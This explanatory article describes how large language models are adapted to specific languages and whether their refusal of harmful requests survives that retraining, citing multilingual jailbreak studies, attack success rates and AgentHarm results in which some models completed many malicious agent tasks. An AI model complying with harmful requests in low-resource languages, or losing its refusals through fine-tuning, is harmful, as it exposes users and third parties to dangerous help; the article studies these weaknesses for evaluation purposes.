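# Language-Specialized Large Language Models and the Transfer of Safety Across Languages

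## What language-specialized models are

A language-specialized model is a large language model that its developers built or adapted to work best in one language, or in the few languages of one country. Arabic, Bulgarian and Hebrew all have such models. A multilingual model, by contrast, serves many languages at once. Specialized models exist largely because most large language models perform worse in languages other than English. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) attributes this to the dominance of English in their training data.

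Many developers of specialized models start with another developer's multilingual model, train it further on text in the language of interest, and release the result under a new name. The extra training may weaken the original model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and that tendency may not carry over fully to that language.

### From text to assistant

Language models read and write text as tokens. A token may be a whole common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a single byte. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens for Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Qwen3 models have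 between 0.6 billion and 235 billion parameters.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Qwen's developers used about 36 trillion tokens: over 30 trillion of general text in every language the model family covers, then about 5 trillion weighted towards science, coding and reasoning, and finally hundreds of billions from long documents. The result, called a base model, continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. For example, it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions.

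Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it example answers, train it on people's preferences between answers, and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Qwen3's larger models went through two stages focused on reasoning and two on general use, while the smaller ones learned from the larger ones' outputs. Alibaba publishes both the base models and the finished assistants, so anyone who adapts Qwen3 can start from either.

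Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to handle harmful requests, usually by refusing them. Some safety work comes earlier. For example, Qwen's developers labelled over 30 trillion tokens of pretraining text for safety and other properties to help them filter and mix it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Testers often report an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful test prompts to which a model gives an answer judged unsafe.

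Developers sometimes publish refusal rates instead of attack success rates (ASRs). Mistral, a French company, reports that its Large 4 model refuses 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests, averaged over prompts from three public test sets. But an answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful if it is evasive or, in a language the model handles badly, gibberish, so subtracting a refusal rate from 100% does not give an ASR.

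A model has open weights if its developer lets anyone download the weights, run them on their own machines and train them further. Specialization depends heavily on open-weight models. The parent model is the one a developer starts from, the target language is the language the new model should serve, and continued pretraining is further next-token training on large amounts of target-language text. Terms vary between papers. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* calls this step "language-specific post-training", although it does not involve turning the model into an assistant.

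A high-resource language has plenty of digital text and many tools and tests, while a low-resource language has little text and few tools or tests. The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much of it a given model was trained on. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) points out that Chinese made up only 0.13% of the pretraining data of Llama 2, a model family from Meta. A language can therefore be high-resource overall but scarce in a particular model's training data.

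### Sorting the models

Most of these systems differ in how many languages they support and in whether their developers trained them from scratch or from a parent model.

| | Trained from scratch | Trained from a parent model |
|---|---|---|
| One language, or one country's few | Jais (Arabic, with English) | BgGPT (Bulgarian) |
| Many languages | Apertus (over 1,800) | EMMA-500 (over 500) |

Jais is the clearest example of a specialized model trained from scratch. The Emirati company G42, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the American hardware maker Cerebras launched it in August 2023 with 13 billion parameters, and a 30-billion-parameter version followed that November. The training data mixed Arabic, English and computer code. The model also works in English, but its developers built it for Arabic because the language has about 400 million speakers and earlier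 models had learned it from limited and often poor web text.

BgGPT's developers instead continued pretraining a parent model, using a technique called Branch-and-Merge. *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (2025) describes the technique as adding knowledge of Bulgarian while preserving the parent's existing abilities. Dicta-LM, for Hebrew, is in the same cell of the table.

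Continued pretraining can also extend a model to many more languages, as it did for EMMA-500, which covers more than 500. Adding this many languages lowers performance on some benchmarks, and the losses depend on the parent model. *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025) compared several generations of Llama parents and found that Llama 3 and 3.1 got worse on more benchmarks after the extra training than Llama 2 did. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion, so a plausible explanation is that heavily trained parents are harder to change without damage.

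Apertus shows why national origin is a bad way to sort models, since a country can want its own model without wanting one specialized in its own language. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025, in versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. It is a public, national project that people discuss as a case of AI sovereignty, but it covers more languages than any other model in the table.

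Some systems don't fit the table well. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) adapts Qwen3 and other parent models to 20 African languages, and to 50 in one variant. That is far more than the few languages a single-country model covers, but far fewer than Apertus covers.

Multilingual models keep adding languages, but the usual argument for specializing is the "curse of multilinguality", the idea that training on very many languages weakens a model's performance in each. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) offers some support. In most of the target languages, its small adapted models matched or beat multilingual models with over 22 times as many parameters, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B and Google's Gemma 3 4B. Models for a single language also generally did better than multilingual ones of the same size on a test of grammatical preferences. The main exceptions were English and Northern Sámi,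 the lowest-resource language in the study, which benefited most consistently from multilingual training. However, a model can tell a well-formed sentence from a bad one and still know little about the world, and the paper concludes that this grammatical skill takes relatively little capacity.

The African results support the same conclusion. *AfriqueLLM* compared Qwen3 with its more multilingual successor Qwen3.5 as parent models and found that a parent's broader language coverage helped very little with African languages it had not seen, while a modest amount of text in those languages brought large gains. The variant trained for 50 languages scored 58.30 on the 20 best-resourced languages, the same as the narrower variant. The curse of multilinguality is therefore a tendency that good data can offset, at least at this scale.

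### Qwen and Mistral

Qwen3 and Mistral's models are multilingual, though lists of language-specialized models often include them as Chinese and French systems, respectively. Qwen's developers pretrained Qwen3 on text in 119 languages and dialects, up from 29 for its predecessor, Qwen2.5. Mistral says the training data for Large 4, which it trained from scratch, covers more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union.

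Developers report these counts themselves, and they count a language if it occurs in the training data or if they claim to support it. The counts don't measure how well the model writes each language. Coverage can also be uneven across regions. *AfriqueLLM* lists Afrikaans, Swahili and northern dialects of Arabic as the only languages of Africa that Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model supports.

The grouping is still understandable, partly because of where the companies are based. Alibaba has its headquarters in Hangzhou and Mistral is French. American firms lead the field, so readers can easily assume that a model from another country specializes in that country's language. Mistral encourages a related association when it presents Large 4 as European-trained and built for "AI sovereignty", but that claim is about control and infrastructure, not language coverage.

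Another reason is Qwen3's strong performance outside English, for which the evidence is decent but comes from its developer. Qwen's team compared its largest Qwen3 base model with four other open models on three multilingual tests. The model scored highest on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages (83.53), and on MMMLU, a translated test of general knowledge (86.70). On INCLUDE, which draws on regional knowledge, it scored 73.46, behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 75.17.

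Mistral also sells regional models, which fall between its general models and language-specialized ones. In February 2025 it introduced Saba, a 24-billion-parameter model for Arabic and many languages of Indian origin, with particular strength in Tamil. Mistral (2025) called it the first of its "specialized regional language models" and claimed that it gave more accurate and relevant answers than models over five times its size. Saba serves a region that spans many countries, so it is broader than a strictly language-specialized model but much narrower than Large 4. It is also unclear whether Saba was built from an existing model. Mistral's announcement mentions curated datasets from the Middle East and South Asia but does not name a parent model. The Decoder wrote that the architecture probably mirrored that of Mistral Small 3, a general model of the same period, but this would not prove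 that the two models share weights.

For safety, the most important reason is that developers build specialized models on both Qwen and Mistral models. *AfriqueLLM* builds on Qwen models, and Mistral offered Saba as a base for more specific regional adaptations. The Straits Times article *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* describes Qwen as the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world. A user of a specialized model may therefore be talking to a retrained Qwen or Mistral model without knowing it, and people can easily take the label "Qwen-based" to mean "like Qwen".

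Both families have had new releases since Qwen3. Alibaba (2026) released Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and raised the count to 201 languages and dialects, adding Hawaiian and Fijian among others. The flagship Qwen4-Max followed in November without open weights, so the smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B is more useful for building specialized models. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported the release of its weights on 4 December. Qwen distributes them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification and commercial use.

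Mistral's current open flagship, Large 4, has 1 trillion parameters. The company opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Few developers of national-language models could afford to retrain a model that large, but Mistral intends to build a new generation of its own specialized models on it.

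### Why safety became a question

Concern about safety outside English dates from 2023 and is based on models that developers have since replaced. Wang and colleagues found that four widely used systems of that year all gave unsafe answers more often in other languages than in English. The share of unsafe answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT was 1.0% in English and averaged 15.9% in other languages. For Vicuna, an open model, it was 6.0% in English and averaged 33.4% in other languages. Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 had higher shares in English, 10.3% and 14.6%, but smaller increases in other languages. Bengali had the highest unsafe share overall, at 37.4% for ChatGPT and 81.6% for Vicuna, while French and Spanish stayed much closer to English. Deng and colleagues, in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, and Yong, Menghini and Bach, in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak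 GPT-4*, described the same weakness that year. The four systems Wang and colleagues tested were general-purpose models, and they were weakest in languages with little training data. A specialized model has been trained on far more text in its target language, which should help it recognise harmful requests in that language. But if it was built from a finished assistant, that extra training also changed the weights on which its refusals depend.

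## How a model is adapted to a new language

Developers mostly follow the same sequence when adapting a model. They choose a parent model, check how well its tokenizer handles the target language, and extend the vocabulary if it does badly. They then collect target-language text, mix in some English, and continue pretraining the model on this mixture. Finally, they test which abilities it has gained or lost. These choices affect how much the new model differs from its parent, and so how much of the parent's behaviour it is likely to keep.

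### Choosing a parent and checking its tokenizer

Developers start from a parent model mainly to reduce training costs. The best open-weight models have already learned from trillions of tokens, and an adapted model can keep most of that knowledge with a small fraction of the training. Developers compare candidates on size, licence and test scores, and decide whether to start from a base model or a finished assistant. They also have to check the tokenizer, which can make a strong model impractical in a particular language.

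A tokenizer's vocabulary comes from a sample of text. The most common method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often. Frequent words in the sample become single tokens, while words from languages that are rare in the sample stay split into several. The vocabulary normally stays the same after that, so text in those languages takes more tokens, and therefore more computation, every time someone uses the model.

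The standard measure of this is fertility, the average number of tokens per word:

fertility = total tokens ÷ total words

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, calculates fertility by dividing the total number of tokens in a body of text by the total number of words, because an average of sentence-by-sentence ratios is unstable when sentences are short. Higher fertility makes commercial models more expensive to use, since companies usually charge by the token, and slows output, since a model writes one token at a time. It also reduces how much text fits in the context window, the limited number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. The table shows the effects on price and context for a window of 32,768 tokens and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

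| | 1.3 tokens per word | 3.5 tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| Words that fit in the window | about 25,200 | about 9,400 |
| Tokens for 1,000 words | 1,300 | 3,500 |
| Price of 1,000 words | $0.0013 | $0.0035 |

The two fertilities are illustrative round numbers, but both are realistic. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) gives 1.3 for English and 1.7 for German with the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, measured 3.62 for Ukrainian and 5.73 for Greek with Qwen3's tokenizer. Higher fertility also increases the computing time needed for training, because the same text becomes more tokens.

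The figures are per word, and languages differ in how much meaning a word carries. Hebrew and Finnish often attach to a noun what English expresses with a separate "in" or "from", so a translation tends to have fewer words than the English original. Somide treats the ratio of two fertilities as a measure of how many more tokens one language needs to express the same meaning, but this is exact only if both versions have the same number of words. For languages like Hebrew and Finnish, the ratio usually overstates the difference.

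A large vocabulary doesn't guarantee low fertility. Ovcharov ran six tokenizers on parallel text (the same sentences in each language). DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 both have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, but DeepSeek V3 needed 3.07 tokens per Ukrainian word and Llama 3.3 only 2.32. Qwen3 has a larger vocabulary than either and did worst. It splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into nine pieces, while Llama 3.3 splits it into four. Ovcharov argues that the number of merges devoted to Cyrillic matters more than the total. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) estimates that a 1,000-word court decision takes about 2,434 tokens with Llama 4 and 3,902 with Qwen3. A long list of supported languages therefore doesn't show that a model's tokenizer handles each of them efficiently.

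Developers sometimes reuse each other's tokenizers, and fertility can't distinguish between candidate models that share one. According to *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), Mistral Large 3, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra and Apertus use the same tokenizer, so their fertility is identical in every language.

Fertility is also a weak guide to quality. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compared three small models on Nepali written in Latin letters. Gemma-2-2B had the most efficient tokenizer, at 2.72 tokens per word, but predicted the test text worst, and its answers overlapped least with the reference answers. Llama-3.2-3B predicted the text best despite a fertility of 2.94. The models differ in size and training, and their fertilities span only about 10%, so a bigger gap might well matter more. Still, it seems sensible to use fertility to estimate cost and context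 use, and to test quality directly.

### Extending the vocabulary

If every suitable parent has a poor tokenizer for the target language, a developer can add tokens to one of those tokenizers. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a method that resumes the BPE merging process on text that includes the new languages. Most of the old tokens carry over unchanged, and each new token is an exact combination of old ones.

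The model's weights include a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, so each new token needs a row. The developer copies the old rows and sets each new row to the average of the rows for the old tokens it replaces. For example, if a word used to take four tokens, its new single token starts with the average of those four rows. These averages are only rough starting values, and continued pretraining has to improve them.

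A simpler approach is to train a separate tokenizer on the target language and append its entries to the old vocabulary. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) found that resuming the old tokenizer's merges usually compresses text better. The advantage exceeded 20% for Uzbek in some settings but was close to zero for Urdu.

*In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) applied the method to eight Indian languages. The developers expanded the vocabulary from 131,072 to 163,072 entries, which cut mean fertility from 3.55 to 2.18 tokens per word. A 32,768-token window therefore holds about 15,000 words instead of about 9,200. They then continued pretraining on about 1.27 trillion tokens, far more than most national projects can collect or afford.

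Extending the vocabulary increases the computation needed for every token the model writes, and the reduction in token count depends on the script people type in. Tamil took 2.31 tokens per word in its own script but 5.96 in Latin letters. Extension may also weaken safety if the parent model is already a finished assistant. The parent learned to refuse harmful requests written in the old tokens, and the same words may now be encoded as new tokens that were absent from its safety training.

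### Dicta-LM 3.0: a full example

Dicta-LM 3.0 is a family of Hebrew models whose developers documented most of the adaptation process. In *Dicta-LM 3.0*, Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026) separately adapted the base versions of three parent models: Mistral-Small-3.1 (24 billion parameters), Nvidia's Nemotron Nano V2 (12 billion) and Qwen3 (1.7 billion).

The team wanted models that would be practical to run in Hebrew, so they required each parent model to have a tokenizer that handles Hebrew efficiently. Many tokenizers break common Hebrew words into several pieces. The team doesn't report how many tokens each parent uses per Hebrew word, so it is hard to tell how much the three parents differ or which candidates were rejected. They also don't mention extending the vocabulary, which is unnecessary if the tokenizer is good enough.

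The team assembled about 100 billion tokens of Hebrew. About 65% came from more than 150 terabytes of raw web data, and another 17% from social media. The rest included news, parliamentary transcripts, legal documents, academic papers and books, some of which the team scanned itself. Several companies contributed internal data. This was a major effort for a language like Hebrew, but Qwen3's developers used about 360 times as many tokens.

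They also added about 30 billion tokens of English, roughly a quarter of the mixture, because English text limits catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training, and may help the model apply reasoning learned from English to Hebrew questions. For the Nemotron model, they took all the English from a corpus that Nvidia had already used to pretrain the parent.

Training took place in two phases on 80 Nvidia H200 GPUs. In the first, each model trained on all 130 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096. In the second, it trained on another 18 billion tokens in sequences of about 65,000, mostly from longer documents, to learn to handle long inputs. Hebrew made up 75% of the data in both phases.

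The table compares the resulting base models with their parents. The Hebrew averages cover six tests and the English averages three.

| Parent | Hebrew: parent | Hebrew: adapted | English: parent | English: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.1, 24B | 66.0 | 72.5 | 76.1 | 74.8 |
| Nemotron Nano V2, 12B | 53.7 | 66.5 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 43.3 | 51.5 | 58.2 | 60.2 |

The Hebrew gains are large, especially on questions about Israel, where the 24-billion-parameter model scored 82.7, up from its parent's 58.5. It scored 1.3 points lower than its parent on one Hebrew test, question answering.

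Shmidman and colleagues conclude that the models kept more than 98% of their parents' English abilities. This is true of the average scores, but some individual scores changed more. The smallest model fell from 74.4 to 70.2 on common-sense questions, and its average rose only because its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, went from 38.8 to 50.6. Part of its English training text came from a dataset made for post-training, which may explain that jump. The three short-answer tests are also a narrow check on forgetting, and none of them measures how a model handles harmful requests.

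Developers are most likely to check English, so losses in other languages can go unnoticed. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* reports perplexity figures for Swallow, a Japanese adaptation of Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter base model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It fell from 17.8 to 14.1 in Japanese and from 31.6 to 28.2 in English, but rose from 51.0 to 91.0 in Chinese. German and Indonesian also got slightly worse. The Chinese results varied enormously from sentence to sentence, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the pattern is what one would expect if a model forgets mainly the languages missing from the new training mixture.

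Dicta then turned its base models into assistants by training them on example conversations, about half in Hebrew and half in English. It made most of the Hebrew examples by translating English ones with Dicta-LM itself. It also filtered the conversations by rule, removing refusals among other things. This may have stopped the models from turning down harmless questions, but it also removed examples of the behaviour that safety training tries to teach.

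### What happens without English

Mixing English into the training data is meant to preserve the model's English, but Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, found that it can also be critical for performance in the target language, and that this effect doesn't show up in perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error that training tries to reduce. A perplexity of 3 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely tokens.

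Researchers adapted Llama 2, whose pretraining data was overwhelmingly English, to Basque, Arabic and Indonesian. They used 4.5 to 4.7 billion tokens of text per language and did not change the vocabulary. For each language, they trained one version on that language alone and another on a mixture with 20% English. For Basque, they repeated the comparison with a larger Llama 2 and two newer base models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

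They measured perplexity in the target language, accuracy on multiple-choice tests written in that language, and in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. To test in-context learning independently of language, they built a benchmark called Copain. In one of its tasks, the prompt shows several lists of three numbers, each followed by its largest number, and the model has to give the largest number in a new list without being told the rule.

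The results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in Basque were as follows. The last three rows are alternatives that Elhady and colleagues tried later.

| Training | Perplexity | Basque tests (%) | Copain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | 23.64 | 27.43 | 44.67 |
| Basque with English | 3.35 | 34.14 | 43.43 |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.89 | 20.12 |
| English in the first 10% of steps only | 3.08 | 35.12 | 42.94 |
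| Basque only, averaged weights | 2.98 | 34.89 | 42.66 |
| Basque only, LoRA | 3.68 | 28.03 | 39.61 |

The Basque-only model predicts Basque text almost as well as the mixed one, but it scores only about three points above chance on the Basque tests and has lost more than half of its in-context learning ability. In all six combinations of parent model and language, the version with English did better on both kinds of test, although each version had the lower perplexity in three of the six. Plausibly, the Basque-only model had learned a good deal of Basque but could no longer make proper use of the examples in a test prompt.

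Without English in the training data, the Copain score fell almost to zero in the first few steps and then recovered slowly and only in part. The weights also changed sharply in this period. Elhady and colleagues measured the change as L2 distance from the parent model, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This distance was 7 times larger without English than with it after 100 steps, and 15 times larger after 1,000. The Basque-only model changed more in its first 10 steps than the mixed model did in all 10,000.

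This suggests that English helps by making the switch to a new language less abrupt. If so, English should be necessary only at the start, and other ways of limiting how far the weights move should also work. Elhady and colleagues tested both predictions, starting with a curriculum, or planned order of training material, that included English only in the first 1,000 steps. It did about as well as including English throughout.

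The second used no English at all. Every η steps, it replaced the weights with an exponential moving average (EMA), a weighted average of their current values and their values η steps earlier:

θ(t) = α · θ(t − η) + (1 − α) · θ′(t)

Here θ′(t) is the weights at step t before averaging, and θ(t) is the weights after it. Elhady and colleagues set α to 0.92, and η to 1 for Basque and Indonesian and 10 for Arabic. With η at 1, a step that would have moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.60 moves it only to 0.508. Some developers use a similar idea when they merge the weights of separately trained models. In Basque, the EMA matched including English data on the language tests and almost matched it on Copain, but the Copain results were less consistent in the other two languages.

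Taken literally, the formula with η at 1 shrinks every step to 8% of its size, much like dividing the learning rate by 12.5. But when Elhady and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth in an early Basque-only run, perplexity ended at 8.29 and Copain at 29.43, both much worse than with the EMA. The formula may therefore leave out something about how they applied the averaging, and developers should be cautious about relying on it alone.

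Restricting changes to a model's weights too much can also keep it from learning the new language well. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, preserved most of the in-context learning but barely improved the Basque scores. Including English in the training data did not always prevent forgetting. In Arabic, the Copain score of the model trained on mixed data still fell from 44.67 to 32.60.

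The benefit of English was smaller for parent models that were already able to handle the target language. English raised scores on the Basque tests by 7.3 points for the larger Llama 2 but only 0.9 for Llama 3.1. Today's parent models can usually handle many more languages than Llama 2 could, so the problem is probably milder for most projects. It would be most serious for languages that hardly appear in the parent's training data.

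Elhady and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can lose an ability while its perplexity in the target language looks good. They did not test refusals, but there is no obvious reason why refusing should be exempt. A developer who wants to know whether refusals survived has to test them directly.

### Training from scratch

The alternative is to train a model from scratch. A recent example is Soofi S, a base model for German and English that a consortium of German research institutes and companies developed with funding from the federal economics ministry. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports training it on about 27 trillion tokens. The model has 31.6 billion parameters but uses only about 3.2 billion for each token, so it takes little compute to run.

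The consortium used up to 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs at a Deutsche Telekom data centre in Munich between 24 March and 13 May 2026, for about 253,000 GPU-hours in total. At an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $1 million, excluding staff, data preparation and earlier experiments. Soofi S was trained on about 180 times as many tokens as each Dicta-LM model. The gap in computation is smaller because Soofi S uses few parameters per token. Computation can be roughly estimated by multiplying tokens by active parameters, a common method that puts Soofi S at about 24 times the largest Dicta-LM.

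Even a model built for German is trained mostly on other material. German made up 7.2% of the first 20 trillion training tokens and 15.3% of the next 6.6 trillion, or roughly 2.5 trillion tokens in total (9%). High-quality German text was still so scarce that the team trained on some of its best web data more than eight times and added machine translations from English. The team says the supply of such text is the main bottleneck for further progress. Hebrew is much further from having enough data for this approach, with the 100 billion tokens that Dicta collected.

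The consortium gained control over the data. It chose the proportion of German at every stage and published an account of each source. Outsiders can obtain about 99% of the mixture; the rest is a licensed archive of German newspapers and trade journals. People who examined one of the published datasets soon found reworded questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, which meant that the model had trained on material from a test used to evaluate it. The developers confirmed the mistake and withdrew the affected scores. They had watched the GPQA score during training but noticed nothing wrong, because it rose gradually, from 32.3 to 43.4, like the scores on other tests. Nobody outside the original company can check the training data of a parent model this way if only its weights are released.

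Soofi S is only partly independent, though, because it copies the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, uses the Nemotron 3 tokenizer and draws heavily on Nvidia's public datasets. The shared architecture makes Nemotron a good baseline for judging the German data. Soofi S averaged 85.3 in German, compared with Nemotron's 80.7, and 77.3 in English, compared with 76.7. It scored slightly lower than Nemotron in factual recall and in competition mathematics posed in German.

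Alibaba's multilingual Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which is about the same size, still beat Soofi S in both languages, scoring 87.6 in German and 81.3 in English. Qwen3.5 is therefore the better starting point for anyone who only wants the best German scores. The case for Soofi S depends on how much a user values knowing and controlling what went into the model. In principle that control extends to safety, since the developers decide which safety examples the model sees and when. They included some in the second stage of pretraining. So far they have described only a base model, and they list the post-training needed to make it an assistant as future work.

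## What safety training an adapted model inherits and receives

An adapted model's safety training depends first on whether its developer started from a base model or a finished assistant. A base model has had no post-training, so it has little or no training in refusing harmful requests, although some developers, including the Soofi S consortium, add safety examples during pretraining. A developer who adapts a base model, as Dicta did, therefore has to supply nearly all of the refusal training. A model adapted from a finished assistant inherits its parent's refusals, but the new training may weaken them. The label "Qwen-based" can refer to a model built from either starting point.

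### Starting from a base model

Typhoon-S, a Thai assistant, is a well-documented example. It is based on ThaiLLM-8B, which the ThaiLLM project made by continuing to pretrain Qwen3-8B-Base on 64 billion tokens of Thai text. ThaiLLM-8B is still a base model and does not reliably follow instructions. In *Typhoon-S*, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026) of the Thai company SCB 10X turned it into an assistant, using a method they wanted a small national team to be able to afford. The method took about two days on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs.

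The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with good answers and learns to predict each answer token by token. The team used 340,000 examples:

- 200,000 general examples in English, sampled from a public collection called Tulu 3
- 100,000 examples of using software tools, also in English
- 40,000 examples in Thai

To make the Thai examples, they translated real users' English prompts, added prompts from existing Thai datasets, and had Alibaba's Qwen3-235B write the answers. They attached constraints that a program can check and discarded answers that failed the checks or that the model itself rated too low.

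The second stage was on-policy distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. In ordinary distillation the student learns only from fixed texts, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In the on-policy version it writes some of the training text itself. Each step works as follows:

1. The training program picks a prompt. A quarter of the time, the student writes an answer to it. Otherwise, the program takes a ready-made answer from the training data.
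2. The teacher processes the prompt and the answer, and at each position computes a probability for every token that could come next.
3. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over all positions in the answer:

D = Σ T(v) · ln[T(v) / S(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to v. Suppose a prompt asks for something harmful, and the teacher assigns 90% to a token that begins a refusal and 10% to one that begins a compliant answer. If the student assigns them 30% and 70%, the divergence is about 0.79. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to about 0.04. Distillation can therefore pass on refusals even if nobody labelled any examples as safety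 training, but probably only if the prompts include requests that the teacher would refuse.

The teacher for the final model was a finished Qwen3 assistant with 30 billion parameters. The 160,000 distillation examples came from the same three sources as the first-stage data and included all of the Thai examples.

Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai first tested the method on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Adding distillation raised the average score from 37.45 to 43.94. The biggest gain was on a test of writing natural Thai with some English mixed in, where the score rose from 65.4 to 93.4. When they left out the Thai examples, the score for following instructions in Thai fell from 73.35 to 57.44 with supervised fine-tuning alone, but only from 75.98 to 72.62 with distillation as well. Apparently, a model can learn to follow instructions in Thai from a teacher without seeing any Thai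 examples, but it learns this much less well from English example answers alone. The same might be true of refusals, but they did not measure this.

The team reports no safety tests. Its 14 scores cover chat, instruction following, language mixing, knowledge, mathematics, programming and tool use. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai describe the finished model as "aligned". AI safety researchers often use that word for models that behave as people intend, but here it seems to mean that the model follows instructions and does so properly in Thai. The Tulu 3 sample covers many kinds of task and may well include some refusals, but the team does not discuss them when it describes the data.

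The final Typhoon-S model averaged 71.20 on tests written originally in Thai, compared with 66.66 for Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's assistant of the same size. It did worse on graduate-level science questions in English (31.31 against 41.41) and much worse on programming (33.49 against 63.39). Someone who switches from Qwen3-8B to Typhoon-S for its better Thai also loses Alibaba's post-training, including its safety training, except for whatever Typhoon-S learned from its Qwen teacher. Nobody can tell from the published scores how much it learned.

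### Starting from a finished assistant

The same team also adapted a finished assistant. It started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and used reinforcement learning to make an agent that answers Thai legal questions by searching and reading a collection of legal texts. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, was:

L = L_RL + λ · b · L_text

Here L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, based on whether the final answer is correct, and L_text is the error in predicting legal text. λ is 0.1, and b is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The model therefore mostly practises the task but learns legal content in some steps.

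Accuracy on a test of Thai legal questions rose from 46.1% to 78.0%, slightly above the 75.3% of OpenAI's GPT-5 in a comparable set-up. The average of the 14 general scores rose from 48.07 to 49.35 after training, and the team concludes that there was no severe forgetting. This conclusion is reasonable for the abilities the team tested. But the reward gave no credit for refusing harmful requests, and none of the general tests would have shown whether the model had become less likely to refuse them.

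The British company Locai Labs built a much larger model, Jupiter-N, from Nemotron 3 Super, a finished Nvidia assistant with 120 billion parameters. Nvidia lists seven supported languages for Nemotron, none of them Celtic. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes adding Welsh, knowledge of British culture, and better command-line use. The Welsh data consisted of about 37,500 translation examples from legislation and parliamentary proceedings, plus 20,000 chats that a Qwen model translated from English.

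To limit forgetting, Locai Labs trained with LoRA, which kept the parent's weights frozen, and used replay, mixing in examples from the parent's post-training data or answers the parent wrote. The replayed examples made up about 22% of the training examples and covered chat, instruction following and reasoning. None of the nine training datasets has safety as its stated purpose, so any protection that replay gave to refusals was indirect.

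Drayson's early trials show that new training can disturb what an assistant has already learned. After a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model was trained on replay data and translated Welsh chats, its score on a Welsh knowledge test rose from 29.25 to 37.50, but its instruction-following score fell from 83.7 to 76.9. Drayson also changed other settings between runs, so the Welsh data may not be the only cause. The final mixture included more instruction-following data from the parent model's training, and the 120-billion-parameter model followed instructions slightly better than its parent.

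Jupiter-N did get a safety test. AgentHarm, from the UK's AI Safety Institute, gives a model that can use tools 110 malicious tasks in areas such as fraud and cyberattacks. After training, the share of tasks the model completed fell from 78.6% to 73.4% with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and from 55.4% to 53.8% with it on. Drayson counts this as an improvement in safety, but even the larger drop is only about six tasks out of 110, so the change could easily be chance. A safer conclusion is that the training did no obvious damage to this kind of refusal.

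The parent's own scores are more worrying, because Nemotron 3 Super completed over half of the harmful tasks even with reasoning on. A developer could preserve its behaviour perfectly and still release a model that often helps with such tasks. Drayson reports no safety test in Welsh, the language in which Jupiter-N differs most from its parent.

### Merging weights

A developer can also adapt a base model and then add the parent's post-training by arithmetic. The parent's base model and its finished assistant have the same architecture, so subtracting one set of weights from the other gives the change that post-training made. In the simplest version, the developer adds this change to the adapted base model:

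merged = adapted base + (parent's assistant − parent's base)

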